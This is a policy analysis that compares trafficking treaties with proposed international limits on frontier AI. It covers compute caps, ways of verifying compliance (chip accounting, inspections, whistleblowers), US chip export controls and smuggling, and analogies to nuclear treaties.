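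There is also direct evidence that cutting supply can reduce harm for a time. In 1995 American agents shut down two companies that supplied chemicals for making methamphetamine, the kind of trade that the 1988 convention requires members to control. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found that the drug's price in California tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. The price returned to normal within four months, and most of the other effects had faded within 18 months.

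Critics say prohibition causes much of the harm that people blame on drugs. Transform, a British group that campaigns for legal regulation, calls the global system "a staggering generational failure". IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026) argues that illegal markets adapt to police pressure instead of shrinking.

The critics' best evidence concerns violence. Dell (2015) compared Mexican towns where the party leading the country's drug war narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. Chance largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Drug-related killings rose sharply where the party won, apparently because crackdowns weakened the local gang and rivals fought to replace it. Trafficking also moved to other routes, where violence then rose.

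Other harms depend more on national choices. About 5.9 million people had formal contact with the criminal justice system over drug offences in 2024, roughly two-thirds of them for use or possession. Only one in 12 people with a drug disorder was in treatment. UNODC links half a million deaths a year to drugs, and two-thirds of these come from infectious diseases, mainly hepatitis C, which spreads through shared needles. But the conventions allow treatment and clean-needle programmes. Portugal decriminalised possession of small amounts in 2001 and stayed in all three treaties.

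The treaties themselves probably add less than either side implies, because many governments would ban heroin without them. But they do constrain some governments. Bolivia left the 1961 convention in 2012 and rejoined the next year with an exception for chewing coca leaves, so membership evidently mattered to it. Canada, however, legalised cannabis in 2018, remained a member and faced no obvious penalty. The drug control regime has probably kept use below what it would be if companies could sell cocaine and heroin like beer. It is much less clear whether the regime reduces harm overall, because that depends on weighing the addiction it prevents against the violence and imprisonment it causes.

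### From laws to less harm

| | Effect on laws | Effect on harm | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material and equipment | Wider duties to guard material and control exports | Theft is very likely harder, largely thanks to American-funded security | How many sales succeed |
| Small arms | Stronger controls in some importing countries, little change in large exporters | None shown | How many guns traffickers move, and whether members refuse more exports |
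| People | Large, though American pressure shares the credit | None shown | How many victims there are, and whether the number is rising |
| Drugs | Bans nearly everywhere, some of which would exist anyway | Use is probably lower than under legal sale, but the market has grown | Whether the harm prevented exceeds the harm caused |

Trafficking treaties have changed laws much more reliably than they have reduced harm. They have no proven effect on small arms or human trafficking, but this is weak evidence that they failed, because the data are so poor that even a 20% fall could go unnoticed. The data on drugs are better and show a growing market, so it is harder to argue that treaties have reduced drug trafficking.

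The nuclear record is probably the best of the four because governments could secure the material at its source. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are extremely hard to make, and few places hold them, so guarding or removing them can prevent most trafficking before any smuggler is involved. By contrast, coca can be growing in another valley within a couple of years, and human traffickers can find new victims wherever people are desperate for work.

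## What does the record say about international limits on AI?

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits how powerful the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier AI, can become. Like controls on nuclear material, most proposals for a treaty on advanced AI would target a scarce ingredient, in this case specialised computer chips. Companies need thousands of these chips to train a frontier system, and few firms can make them.

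### What governments have agreed so far

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Every government has a seat, but the meetings are for sharing experience and building common approaches, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's agency for digital technology. A week earlier, a UN panel of 40 independent experts had warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. In comments submitted before the Dialogue, most groups ranked safety first, but governments gave priority to building their own capacity. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that AI governance is still largely voluntary and that the UN's approach cannot bind the United States or China.

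The closest thing to a binding treaty on AI is a convention on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation, opened for signature in September 2024. A Dutch government record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Overheid.nl), lists 21 signatories, including the United States, and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council member states, and the EU's does not count towards those three. Even if enough signatories ratified this month, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

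Reports of AI treaties are worth checking against official records. An update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) said that the convention would enter into force in November 2025, after ratifications by Britain, France, Norway and others, but none of those three countries has ratified it.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI would do little to limit frontier AI even if it were in force. Article 3 exempts national defence and most research on unreleased systems, and it lets members exempt activities that protect their national security (Council of Europe, 2024).

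The United States and China have taken some informal steps. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That may require little of either army, since "involved" could mean approving every strike or just switching the system on. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the two leaders remain far apart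 on anything more ambitious.

Some American analysts prefer talks to a binding agreement. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that a binding deal could hold back countries that honour it and help those that don't. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices instead of an arms-control agreement. R Street's worry is reasonable, but it applies mainly to agreements that nobody can verify.

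### Proposals to limit training

Most proposed treaties would regulate AI systems according to how much computation, or compute, developers use to train them. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposed thresholds and found that they ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the top of that range.

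Crossing a threshold would usually trigger tests and audits rather than a ban. Some proposals would allow only a joint international laboratory to train still larger models, and a few also set a limit that nobody may exceed. Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty under which national AI safety institutes could pause a project if they found the risks unacceptable. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design tests that reliably show a system is safe.

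*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances by capping the size of training runs and banning some kinds of research. Current AI applications would remain available.

A fixed cap on compute would weaken over time because developers keep finding more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year, after five years a developer could achieve within the cap what would have taken 32 times as much compute at the start. Some researchers therefore want members to review the cap every year, and others every couple of months. The Montreal Protocol is a useful precedent because its members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical without ratifying the change.

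Under most proposals, the limits on AI would eventually end or loosen. Finke examined how eight past agreements deal with their own ending and found that none specifies how to tell whether it has achieved its purpose. They mainly cover what happens if a member wants to leave early.

Finke suggests terms for a compute cap agreed by NATO countries and China. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A member could also leave with four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider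 started building one.

Governments that would never accept a permanent limit might accept a fixed-term one. But a member that wants to resume training can simply reject every proposed condition and wait for the limit to expire. Meanwhile, developers could stockpile chips to use once it does. New START's expiry in February 2026 shows that limits can lapse even when one side offers to keep observing them.

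### Lessons from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics often object that the technologies are too different, since AI is mostly software, is developed mainly by private companies, and has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ.

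Nuclear history offers both ideas and warnings for limiting AI. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory of mutual assured destruction to argue that countries might refrain from racing to build superintelligence if rivals could sabotage their data centres. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and China might take the same view of an AI treaty that froze an American lead. Still, because governments seriously considered such a plan, it is easier to discuss equally ambitious ones for AI.

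None of this depends on nuclear treaties having worked, so the review is not evidence that an AI treaty would work. Hatz also included only works that engage closely with nuclear history and make recommendations about AI, so the 43 probably leave out researchers who considered the comparison and found nothing useful in it.

The works disagree about how much AI governance can borrow from earlier treaties. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of these stress that software would be much harder to monitor than uranium. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They see no similar understanding about AI yet. Baker is more optimistic and thinks checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear agreements, provided the checks focus on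 chips and researchers develop the methods in time.

### Is AI easier or harder to govern?

The table compares AI with the precedents on six features that affect how well controls work.

| Feature | Nuclear, chemical and ozone controls | Case that AI is easier | Case that AI is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable input | Bomb material is rare and radioactive; many ingredients of poison gas are ordinary chemicals; CFCs show up in the air | Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain | Chips give off no telltale radiation or gas, and finished models are easy to copy |
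| Capable actors | Dozens of countries could build a bomb, and more could make simple poison gas; few companies made most CFCs | Most advanced computing is in the United States and China | Private companies lead, and cheaper methods will let more of them in |
| Civilian value | Reactors and chemical plants are valuable but can operate under inspection; CFCs were useful but replaceable | A cap could leave today's systems in use | Future systems might bring large gains in medicine, science and income |
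| Substitutes | Allies' protection for the bomb, other weapons for gas, new chemicals for CFCs | Smaller or specialised systems may do many of the same jobs | A rival's best system may have no equal, and better algorithms can replace restricted chips |
| Speed of change | Usually years or decades | Large data centres still take months to build | A threshold could be out of date before a treaty takes effect |
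| Cost of one violation | Potentially enormous for nuclear weapons, smaller for gas, slow to build up for CFCs | Slightly exceeding a cap might do no harm | One system could give a decisive advantage or cause irreversible harm |

AI most resembles nuclear technology before a model is trained, and much less afterwards. Each new bomb needs more uranium, but training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, which a thief or a disgruntled employee could copy. Running one copy usually takes far fewer chips than training did. In this respect a model is closer to a frozen vial of anthrax, which a laboratory can grow into tonnes. A treaty that limits training would therefore also need strong security around existing models.

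Inspectors would also have less time to catch violations of limits on AI. Illegal CFC-11 production went on for years before anyone reported it, and the damage was still modest. Frontier training runs tend to last a few months, so an inspector who discovered one after a year would be too late to stop it.

AI's civilian value makes a broad ban very unlikely. But that value could also help negotiators, because a government that wants access to chips has a reason to accept inspections in return. Kaplow found that the NPT's similar offer of peaceful nuclear technology also spread the ability to build a bomb, and sharing chips or models could backfire in the same way.

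### Could countries check that others were complying?

An AI treaty's inspectors would have to check that known data centres were following the rules and that no secret ones existed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to gather evidence. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers many of the same methods but puts more emphasis on inspectors visiting data centres.

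| Method | How soon it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Immediately, with governments' permission | Shows where chips are but not what they are doing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | With relatively little preparation | Depends on whether staff are loyal to the government or lie well |
| Spying | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |
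| Devices and sensors added to existing chips | After more research; one design might take under two years to develop and test | Governments could probably evade current versions |
| Security features built into chips | After more research | Some existing chips may need replacing, and rivals may distrust the manufacturer |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many AI agreements even if verification had to start very soon, although most of the methods they review require years of research. Baker and colleagues say that countries could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The two views are compatible, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. But the methods that are ready soonest are among the most intrusive, so better technology could make an agreement easier to reach.

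One approach is to account for the time that chips spend working. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can do 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors confirm that 6.9 million went on permitted tasks, leaving 300,000 unexplained. If a forbidden training run takes 20 million chip-hours, this centre could not have done it in that month.

The result is less reassuring if many data centres can work together. Twelve centres, each with only 4% of its time unexplained, could together complete the run in six months. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in this kind of distributed training may force inspectors to monitor fairly small sites. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so most of the methods they describe might miss smaller projects.

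A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest part of the system. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation at a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a secret one, it would build a secret one. Scher and Thiergart therefore favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for hidden buildings. Tracking works only if smugglers cannot divert many of the chips in transit.

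### What American chip controls show

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls test whether limiting the supply of chips can slow a determined country down, although they are not a treaty and China has not agreed to them.

Smugglers evade the controls. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the US Senate in December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening, according to PBS News.

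Chinese companies have also been able to get around the controls legally by renting computing power from data centres in other countries instead of importing chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day, and their governments' disputes over chips remained unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

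The best sign that access to foreign computing power matters comes from Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company. The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. But this is a forecast, and the company may still get some access through licences or smugglers. People at Chinese companies might also exaggerate the damage to discourage further controls, or understate it to reassure investors.

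Smuggling, like the illegal CFC-11 factories, is evidence that the controls have some effect even though people evade them, because companies would not bother with smugglers if they could buy the same chips openly. It does not show how large that effect is. Finke cites an estimate that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. The controls may have widened it by depriving Chinese companies of chips, or narrowed it in the long run by pushing those companies to develop their own chips and more efficient methods.

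Researchers could test whether the November rule had an effect by comparing Chinese companies that relied heavily on foreign data centres with those that did not, before and after the rule took effect. If the first group's releases slowed more, that would be good evidence that the rule mattered, unless those companies were already running into other problems. Researchers should also track the price of smuggled chips and the number sold.

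Even if the controls had a large effect, that would show only that one powerful country and its partners can restrict a rival's supply, not that rivals can agree to restrain themselves. The controls could help with a future agreement by keeping chips in fewer countries, as Scher and Thiergart point out, but they could also convince China that any such agreement was another attempt to hold it back. Baker and colleagues suggest a bargain in which the United States would sell more chips to countries that let others verify how they use them.

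### What optimists and pessimists can infer

Optimists can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals but cooperated on the NPT, which probably slowed the spread of the bomb. AI also has two leading countries and a scarce input. If the United States and China decided that uncontrolled AI threatened them both, they could accept limits and press other countries to do the same.

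A treaty that eventually failed could still provide a valuable delay. Suppose that a treaty caps AI training, and that without it each of five developers would have a 20% chance of training a system above the cap in any given year. If the treaty were as effective as Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate the NPT to be, it would reduce that chance by 83%, to 3.4%. The average wait for the first such system would rise from about a year and a half to just over six years. But there would still be a 58% chance that at least one developer broke the cap within five years.

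A cap on frontier AI would differ most from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in who gives something up. Under the NPT, the superpowers kept their nuclear weapons and non-nuclear members agreed to go without them, whereas an AI cap would mainly restrict the leaders. Leading powers have rarely given up weapons they still badly wanted, and the American and Soviet cuts in missiles and poison gas are weak counterexamples.

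The Biological Weapons Convention, which failed to stop the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, is a better analogy for pessimists. Biology and AI both seem to be the kind of technology that Vaynman and Volpe found hardest to control, because they are widespread and their civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart.

However, that description fits the use of AI better than the training of frontier models. Training still happens mostly at a few very large sites, so for now it resembles uranium enrichment more than biology. If better methods allow developers to train dangerous systems with fewer chips, the pessimists' analogy will become stronger, and a treaty that inspectors could enforce today might be unenforceable in ten years.

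The incentives to cheat may also be different. Soviet generals could expect their germ weapons to harm an enemy more than their own country. A government that thought it might lose control of an AI system would have less reason to build one in secret, because the system would endanger its own people too. This deterrent works only if leaders believe they could lose control, and Hatz notes that there is no international consensus on AI's risks comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. A government that expects to keep control of its system, and fears that a rival will build one first, has a strong reason to cheat.

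The United States and China could test some of these arguments in a small trial by letting each other's inspectors count the chips at one data centre in each country. If they refused even that, it would suggest that the fear of exposing secrets is a serious obstacle. If they agreed, the trial would show whether inspectors could do the simplest part of the job, though it would not prove that the two countries would accept a cap.
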